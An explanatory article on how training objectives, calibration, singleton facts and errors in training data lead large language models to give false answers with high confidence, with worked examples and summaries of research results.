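# How training dynamics and noisy datasets produce confidently wrong outputs in large language models

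## What does it mean for a language model to be confidently wrong?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large body of writing. It sometimes writes plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Many hallucinations change when a user asks the same question again. Others come back with the same meaning nearly every time, and the model assigns them most of the probability. These are hard to catch because the output shows no sign of doubt.

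Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) recorded one such case in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, and put a few lines before the question in which a child asks for help with a school project. The model answered hydrogen gas. Without those lines, it gave the correct answer, hydrogen chloride. There are at least three ways to assess how sure the model was of its false answer.

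One way to measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities it assigns to its own output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the *answer probability*. If "hydrogen" had a probability of 0.98 and "gas" had 0.95 after it, the answer probability would be 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93. Simhi and colleagues used a common shortcut, recording only the probability of the answer's first token, which is 0.98 in this example. Because no probability can exceed 1, the first token's probability is always at least as high as the answer probability.

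Experimenters can also measure a model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question and grouping those that mean the same thing. *Semantic confidence* is the share of samples in the largest group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to reduce each sample to a short standard answer, then groups the samples by that answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two samples in the same group when each entails the other. It then computes *semantic entropy*, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Semantic entropy is zero when all samples mean the same thing and rises as they spread across groups. If eight of ten samples agree and the other two share a different meaning, semantic confidence is 80% and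 semantic entropy is 0.50. For the hydrogen gas answer, semantic entropy was zero to within rounding error.

The third measure, *stated confidence*, is the certainty a model expresses, in words or as a number, when a prompt asks for it. Simhi and colleagues did not collect it, and it is hard to guess from the other two measures.

### Why the three measures disagree

The simplest reason is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these versions have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. None reaches 0.5, but semantic confidence is 100% because all three mean the same thing. Wording may also explain another of Simhi and colleagues' examples. The model Gemma named "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in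 an area, while the stored answer was "biodiversity". The first token had a probability of only 0.31, but the semantic entropy was zero.

An answer's probability also depends on its length. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of an answer's twenty tokens, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.36. Many researchers therefore report the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which in this case is 0.95. Both measures depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding prompt. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average geometric mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

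Stated confidence is itself generated text, so a model can write "95%" without having given its answer a probability of 0.95. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the stated figure in one model to an internal signal that forms just after the answer, and found that the signal carries information beyond the token probabilities. The stated figure can still be uninformative. When Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models for a number from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the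 questions where they had stated 90 or more. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token-probability confidence on the same questions.

A *confident error* is a false answer that a model gives with high answer probability, high semantic confidence or high stated confidence. A claim about a confident error is incomplete if it omits which of these the experimenter measured.

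### From raw scores to probabilities

The model first computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each candidate token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A token i with logit z(i) therefore has probability p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j). Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens could follow.

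| Next token | Logit | e^logit | Probability | Loss if the text continues this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | 0.349 |
| Canberra | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 | 1.349 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | 3.349 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. If one token's logit is one point higher than another's, the odds in its favor are about 2.7 to 1. At five points, they are about 148 to 1, so moderate changes in the logits can produce near certainty.

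When a model generates text, the software can choose the most probable token each time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many systems apply a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of Sydney in the example rises from 0.705 to 0.879, although the model has not changed. Semantic confidence depends on the temperature, so Nakkiran and colleagues fix it at 1, where samples follow the model's unaltered probabilities.

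The last column of the table shows the *cross-entropy loss*, the penalty that drives most of training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training changes the model's parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on some batch of text. If the text continues with "Canberra", the loss is 1.349 and the step raises that token's probability. If it continues with "Sydney", the step raises the probability of "Sydney" instead, because the formula doesn't account for whether the text is true.

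Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that this loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies in the data. If 70 of 100 such sentences continue with Canberra and 30 with Sydney, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average loss of 0.611. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.765, because the increase in loss on the 30 Sydney sentences is larger than the decrease on the 70 Canberra sentences.

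### The stages of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the thing that the model learns to match changes from one to the next.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code by minimizing only the cross-entropy loss. The resulting base model continues text, so it doesn't always answer a question. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a book on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that follows a quiz question with another quiz question, since such questions tend to come in lists.

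In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on example prompts with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the objective as the same next-token prediction used to train the base model, applied to prompt-response pairs. If a response in the data is wrong, SFT trains the model to produce it exactly as it would a right one.

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers rather than on example responses. People, or other models, mark the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

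Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also removes the judge. The model attempts a task, often many times, and a program checks whether each result matches a stored answer or passes a test. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Not all developers use every stage, but the sequence is common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists SFT, then DPO, then RLVR for two open training recipes, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

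### Calibration

A model's confidence is useful to the extent that it tracks how often its answers are right. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Guo and colleagues write this condition as P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1. The formula applies to all three senses of confidence, and a model may be calibrated in one sense but not in another. Base models, for instance, are often nearly calibrated in semantic confidence.

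Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. A calibrated model would get about 90 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points and makes about 20 more errors than expected. Those excess errors are evidence of bad calibration, but a single confident error is not, because a calibrated model would also get about one in ten of these answers wrong.

Real confidences vary from answer to answer, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

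ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n the total number of answers, acc_m the accuracy in the bin and conf_m its average confidence. In the example, all 100 answers fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. If the model also answers another 100 questions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the new bin has no gap between accuracy and confidence. The ECE then halves to 0.10, although the answers at 90% are as unreliable as before. The absolute value also hides the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can have an ECE of 0.20 too.

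The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, one of several weaknesses that *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) discusses. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 82% confidence, with 46 right, and 50 answers at 98%, with 44 right. If one bin covers everything from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 90% raises the ECE to 0.10.

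Calibration is also little help in judging any particular answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ability to distinguish them is called discrimination and is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

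### A guess phrased as fact

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each reply was a date with no hedge, so a user who saw only one could easily have taken it for a known fact. But the three answers all differed, which is the lowest semantic confidence that three samples can show.

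Such a guess can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Whichever date it writes is right about 0.3% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy even though its answer is almost always false. The unhedged phrasing misleads the reader, but it isn't a measure of confidence in any of the three senses.

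The hydrogen gas answer is a different failure, because the false answer held most of the probability and sampling again returned the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, confabulations, and separate them from cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained the error. Their method detects confabulations by measuring how much the samples differ in meaning, so it doesn't help when the samples agree on something false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes the same point about common misconceptions, since semantic entropy detects uncertainty and a model may have very little uncertainty about a misconception it has absorbed.

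The two failures need different fixes. In the birthday example, the model's probabilities already reflect doubt, and a developer could in principle train the model to express it. When one false answer holds nearly all the probability, there is no such doubt to express, and Yona and colleagues think only better knowledge will fix these "honest mistakes". They use "confident error" more broadly, for any false information that lacks a suitable qualification, so the unhedged birthday answer also counts. That definition suits studies of what users read, but it is too broad for studying how training produces confidence, because it groups a flat distribution over 365 dates with a sharp peak on one wrong gas.

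There is no natural threshold for high confidence. Simhi and colleagues treated answers above a cut-off as right and answers below it as wrong, and chose the cut-off that gave the fewest errors. For one model, this was a probability of 0.5, far below 0.98.

### Errors in the training data

*Label noise* means wrong target answers in training data. The term comes from classification, where annotators label each picture or sentence. Nobody labels the text used in pretraining, but each token is the target for the text before it, so a false sentence on a web page acts as a wrong label. In later stages, label noise can be a false response among the SFT examples, a judge's preference for the worse of two answers, or an incorrect stored answer in RLVR.

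The way errors relate to one another matters, as well as their number. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) contrasts *random errors*, which follow no rule and so are inconsistent with one another across items, with *coherent errors*, which come from one consistent false rule or recur in the same form. A pupil who guesses at sums makes random errors, while one who always forgets to carry makes coherent errors, such as 27 + 15 = 32 and 48 + 36 = 74, which a teacher can predict after seeing a few.

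Typing errors on family-history web pages are mostly random. One page gives an ancestor's birth year as 1837, another as 1873, and a third as 1387. The false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is a coherent error, because many pages repeat it in much the same words. Annotated data can contain both kinds. A tired annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button on a film review adds random errors, while a guideline to mark every review containing the word "not" as negative adds coherent ones, because annotators who follow it will always label "not bad at all" as negative.

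Whether the errors in the training data agree with each other affects how confident a model is. Suppose 60 of 100 pages give the wrong date for an event and the other 40 give the correct one. If the 60 wrong dates are all different, the correct date appears 40 times and each wrong date only once. If all 60 pages repeat the same wrong date, it outnumbers the correct one 60 to 40.

Some disagreement in labels is not noise. Pavlovic notes that annotators may disagree for good reasons, such as when a picture is small and blurred, and that a majority vote turns a six-to-four split into a label that looks unanimous. The stored answers used to grade models can also be wrong. Gemma's answer "species richness" was marked false because the stored answer was "biodiversity", though ecologists use "species richness" to mean the number of species in an area.

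## Would a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A base model would still state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. Kalai and colleagues prove this under a few assumptions. No text contains every fact, so a model must assign probabilities to statements about people and events that its text never mentioned, and most plausible statements of that kind are false.

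Some models never state falsehoods, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus. But both are bad at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining. The proof therefore has to connect errors with good prediction.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues start with a task that is easier than writing. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier receives a plausible statement and labels it valid or false. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are false and picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement valid if that probability is above a threshold, and false otherwise.

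The main result relates the model's errors in writing to its errors in classifying:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the total probability that the model gives to false statements, which is also the share of its output that is false. The term err_iiv is the share of test statements that the classifier labels wrongly. V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible false ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The threshold is 1/|E|. The term δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements above the threshold, p̂(T) is the total probability the model gives them, and p(T) is their share of the source.

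The proof covers the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. Each such statement therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements. Suppose they make up a share b of the source, and so b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives everything below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, since there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest must be on false statements. Combining the results for above and below the threshold gives the bound.

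For example, a town might have 1,000 people, and a source might state one person's birthday at a time, mentioning everyone equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The training text covers 800 of the people. The three models below have all memorized those people's birthdays and differ only in how they treat the other 200 people.

| Model | Treatment of the 200 missing people | err | 2·err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
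|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guesser | Spreads each person's probability over all 365 dates | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Repeater | Never mentions them | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | below 0 |
| One-date guesser | Puts each person's probability on one random date | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.199 | below 0 |

None of the models can recognize the missing birthdays, so err_iiv is about 0.1 for all three. For the even guesser, the bound is almost exactly the true error rate. The repeater makes no errors, but it has a large δ because all its output consists of birthdays that make up only 80% of the source.

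### Why cross-entropy training keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues use a short argument about rescaling. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every statement in T by a number s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they sum to 1. The average cross-entropy loss changes by

−p(T) ln s + ln(s·p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ isn't zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss, so training has not reached a minimum. For instance, if the model gives T a probability of 0.9 and T makes up 0.8 of the source, setting s to 0.44 makes the two match and lowers the loss by 0.044. Training should find an improvement this simple if the model is flexible enough to represent it. The repeater's loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to 200 birthdays that will appear in new text.

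A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. The argument also uses the average loss over the whole source, while real training uses a finite sample. A model that trains on the same sample many times can become more like the repeater.

The evidence that base models are calibrated is good but indirect. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the base model is well calibrated and becomes less so after reinforcement learning. The plots are based on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose among A, B, C and D.

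### Facts that appear once

In the town example, we knew that 200 birthdays were missing. Nobody knows how much a real corpus leaves out, but we can estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next example will be new, called the missing mass, is roughly the share of examples so far that appear exactly once. This is because an example removed from the corpus at random is new relative to the rest only if it appeared once.

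If the town's source produces 1,609 birthday sentences, about 200 people will go unmentioned and about 322 will be mentioned exactly once. The *singleton rate* is the number of people mentioned once divided by the number of sentences, which is 322/1,609, or 20%. This matches the share of people missing. Dividing by the 800 people mentioned would instead give 40%.

Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help to guess another's. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

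err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The key step in the proof is to imagine choosing the missing birthdays after training has finished. The model's probabilities can't depend on them, so on average the classifier mislabels half of the test statements about missing people. Doubling err_iiv then gives roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

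The paper's main example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms matter for smaller datasets. With δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples but under 8% for one million, and the theorem guarantees nothing for the town. A counterpart to the theorem shows that a calibrated model that memorizes what it has seen and guesses evenly otherwise has an error rate no higher than about the singleton rate.

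Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the theorem, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They distinguish arbitrary facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to make errors on systematic facts. Errors on arbitrary facts may persist even with more text, because in many natural datasets a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the dataset grows.

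The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in any large corpus. But it doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, suggests that the cause may be how neural networks store titles, since a database built from the same text would be more reliable.

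### Experiments with singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training example was a film fact listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 examples and then generated 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

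They then fine-tuned four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the singleton rate was lower.

The bound also implies that a model could make fewer errors by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating some training examples while holding the singleton rate fixed. In some bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved the hallucination rate. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained normally for two thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it kept improving in a comparison run without the repetition.

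The effect depended on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. Since most current chat models share GPT-2's decoder-only design, the 40% figure is a poor guide to what developers can expect.

These experiments measured how often the models wrote false statements and how far their overall probabilities were from the true distribution, but not how confident the models were in individual false answers. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by moving probability toward facts the model has learned well, which makes the model more like the repeater in the town example. That helps when a model writes freely and can choose its subject, but not when a user asks for a birthday it hasn't learned.

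### How much confidence the theorem implies

The theorem concerns the total probability on false statements, which can be the sum of many tiny probabilities. The even guesser's wrong birthdays, for example, each have very low answer probability and semantic confidence, like the calibrated guesses in the previous section.

The one-date guesser has the same error rate, but its errors are confident because it would give the same wrong date every time. Cross-entropy training discourages such errors. The guesser's δ is 0.199, and its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to nearly all of the missing birthdays. In this theorem, then, the calibration that makes errors unavoidable also keeps the model from making them confidently.

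The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave in the previous section are consistent with this. If one date had a 90% probability, three different answers would come up less than 3% of the time. But three samples can't show that the distribution was flat, because a model that chose evenly among only twelve dates would also give three different answers about 76% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 had also been through later stages of training, so the trial isn't a direct test of a theorem about base models. OpenAI's summary of the work describes a similar case, in which Kalai and colleagues asked a chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong answers.

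Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could hardly state its real confidence in every such guess, since nobody would naturally say they are "1/365 certain" of a date.

When a calibrated model has no information about which answer is correct, the probability it gives each wrong answer depends on how many answers are plausible. If there are only two, the wrong one gets 50%, much more than any single wrong birthday would get.

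### Confident errors from true text

The flat distribution over dates depends on the facts having no pattern, but many real facts have a partial one. Suppose 80% of people with a certain surname were born in Finland. A calibrated model that has never read about a particular person with that name will assign "Finland" a probability of 80%, and that answer will be wrong for one such person in five. A model trained only on true text can therefore be well calibrated and still give a false answer with fairly high confidence, although calibration limits how often this happens.

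Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also challenge Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but with a different argument. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, the assumption leaves a model almost no chance of writing something both new and correct. In science, however, existing results make some new statements much more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood.

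To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They varied the singleton rate of the training data and counted exact matches with results newer than the models' knowledge. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries in two families of models, though the relation weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. They did not measure the models' confidence in wrong proposals, but the result shows that what a model writes beyond its training text is not necessarily almost all false.

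A model can also fail to learn a pattern that exists. The Is-It-Valid bound covers this case too, because a model that can't represent a rule will misclassify statements that depend on it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. At least half the samples therefore gave the same wrong number, a far higher semantic confidence than in the birthday trial. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors partly to tokens, since the model receives pieces of words instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

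Limited memory can also cause a model trained only on true text to make confident errors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that must judge whether a statement belongs to a fixed list of random facts, such as phone numbers. They assume perfect data and optimal training, and count everything outside the list as false. The singleton theorem doesn't apply because nothing is missing from the data, and the model is limited only by how much information it can store.

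A model that accepts every fact on the list and a share ε of the false statements needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact when facts are rare among plausible statements. Accepting 1% of false statements takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting only 0.1% takes about 10. Each halving of this error rate takes one more bit per fact, and no finite number of bits per fact brings it to zero.

Guo and Li then let the model give each statement a score between 0 and 1 for its probability of being true, and penalize the score with cross-entropy loss. They prove that the best strategy for a model with limited memory is to give every fact a high score, most false statements a score of zero, and the remaining false statements the same high score as the facts. No threshold on the score can then separate those falsehoods from facts. They found the same tendency in small transformers trained on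 random strings, and in larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs.

The score is the model's estimate of how likely a statement is to be true, so it is closest to stated confidence. The result shows that a lack of doubt can come from compression alone, even when the data has no errors or gaps. It doesn't show that a model asked an open question would repeat the same wrong phone number. Access to an external database helps in this setting because the model no longer has to store the facts.

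### Is hallucination inevitable?

The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests that hallucination is inevitable, but they write that their result should not be read this way. Kalai and colleagues state more explicitly that errors are inevitable only for base models, which cross-entropy training keeps calibrated. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text, so its δ would be large.

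Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, giving up calibration is not enough to eliminate hallucination. The model must give zero probability to every statement outside its training data. Nearly all unseen statements are false, so a model that spreads some probability over many of them will put most of it on false ones. If it concentrates that probability on one unseen statement, it has no basis for choosing a true one and will almost surely choose a false one. A model can still abstain safely if the abstention appears in its training data, because it is then not a new statement.

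*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) makes a broader claim, using a diagonal argument from the theory of computation. It puts all possible models in a numbered list and defines the correct answer to question n as something other than what model n answers, so every model is wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a birthday is one of those. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that the errors guaranteed by the diagonal argument can still be rare enough not to matter.

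Kalai and colleagues show that trying to teach a model to abstain by adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not solve the problem. Their theorem already allows the text to contain abstentions, and a calibrated model copies how often they occur. But an "I don't know" in the text reflects what the writer didn't know, which differs from what the model hasn't learned. For example, someone who writes an obituary knows the subject's birthday, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date whether or not it has learned the right one.

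Later training can change this. In OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. This is strong evidence that developers can remove many errors without adding knowledge, though the figures don't measure confidence. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining guessing on tests that give no credit for abstaining, which a later section discusses.

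The journal version adds that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, which here means that its probabilities don't match the training text. A model that says "I don't know" where the text would give a date has a large δ. But it can still be calibrated in the previous section's sense, which compares confidence with accuracy.

Abstaining also discards correct answers when a model can't tell them from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of questions wrongly. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, they had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

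## What does a model learn from text that is wrong or contradicts itself?

The theorem in the previous section holds even for a corpus without errors. Real corpora contain many errors, often alongside the correct answers, and a base model learns from both. As the first section noted, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a model's confidence in a falsehood depends on how often the text repeats it.

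### Why the model copies frequencies

Suppose the same question occurs many times in the training text, with nothing around it to indicate which answer comes next. Let q(i) be the share of occurrences followed by answer i, and p(i) the probability that the model gives that answer. The average cross-entropy loss on the question is

L = −Σ q(i) ln p(i)

The model computes p(i) from logits, and the slope of L with respect to the logit of answer i is p(i) − q(i). If the model gives an answer less probability than its share of the text, the slope is negative and a training step raises that logit. If the model gives it more than its share, the step lowers the logit. The slope is zero for every answer only when each p(i) equals q(i).

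We can check that this is the lowest possible loss by splitting L into two parts:

L = −Σ q(i) ln q(i) + Σ q(i) ln(q(i)/p(i))

The first part is the entropy of the answers in the text, which the model can't change. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, only A is correct, and 60 of 100 documents give a wrong answer. Those 60 may give different wrong answers or all give the same one.

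| | Random errors | One repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (true) | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of B | 20% | 60% |
| Probability of C | 20% | 0% |
| Probability of D | 20% | 0% |
| Lowest possible average loss | 1.332 | 0.673 |

Both columns contain the same amount of false text, but a model that always writes its most probable answer will be right every time in the first case and wrong every time in the second. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the repeated falsehood from 60% to 69%. The loss is also lower in the second case, because repeated text is easier to predict, so a developer who watches only the loss gets no warning.

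If 95 of the 100 documents repeat the falsehood, the model gives it an answer probability of 95%, and about 95% of samples will agree on it. This is a confident error in two of the three senses, even though training has worked as designed by matching the model's probabilities to the text.

Random errors must be far more common to do the same damage. With n possible answers and an error rate e, the true answer has a share of 1 − e and each wrong answer has a share of e/(n − 1). *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) shows that the text carries some information about the truth until the error rate reaches (n − 1)/n. That threshold is 75% for four possible answers and 99.7% for 365 possible birthdays.

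They also trained GPT-2 on about 9 billion tokens of web text while replacing some of the target tokens with random ones. They kept the amount of correct text constant and added errors until half the targets were wrong. The loss on clean test text rose only from 2.87 to 3.59, which they describe as remarkable resilience. Frequency matching predicts nearly the same loss, 3.56. The random tokens come from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so no single wrong token gains much probability, and the model should halve the probability of every real continuation, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The errors made the model less confident but didn't teach it any particular falsehood.

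The derivation assumes that the model reaches the lowest loss on a question that recurs many times, but a model can also memorize a single wrong answer, as a later section explains. It also treats each question separately, but in mathematics a model can learn a rule from one problem and apply it to another, which might favor the correct answer even when half the text is wrong.

### Contradictory solutions to the same problems

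Konstantin Krestnikov tested this possibility in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (posted in March 2026 and since revised). He trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the corpus with random errors, one step of the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake, which might lead to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15 for 3(2x + 5) − 4x. In the corpus with coherent errors, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

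Researchers usually test such a model by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased when an error can take many forms. In his random-error corpus, each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model that only copies frequencies, and can't predict which error will occur, gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then about 12 times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, although the model gives correct and wrong solutions equal total probability.

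His alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors take. The table compares this measure with pair accuracy, the share of problems on which the correct solution beats the one wrong solution in the corpus.

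| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favors correct solutions over random errors by 9 points above the 50% baseline, or by 37 points when measured by pair accuracy. On a second corpus, the summed share at the same size was 59.4%. Smaller models score low because they assign probability to solutions that never occurred, so their scores don't show a preference for falsehood. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave correct solutions a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

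The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

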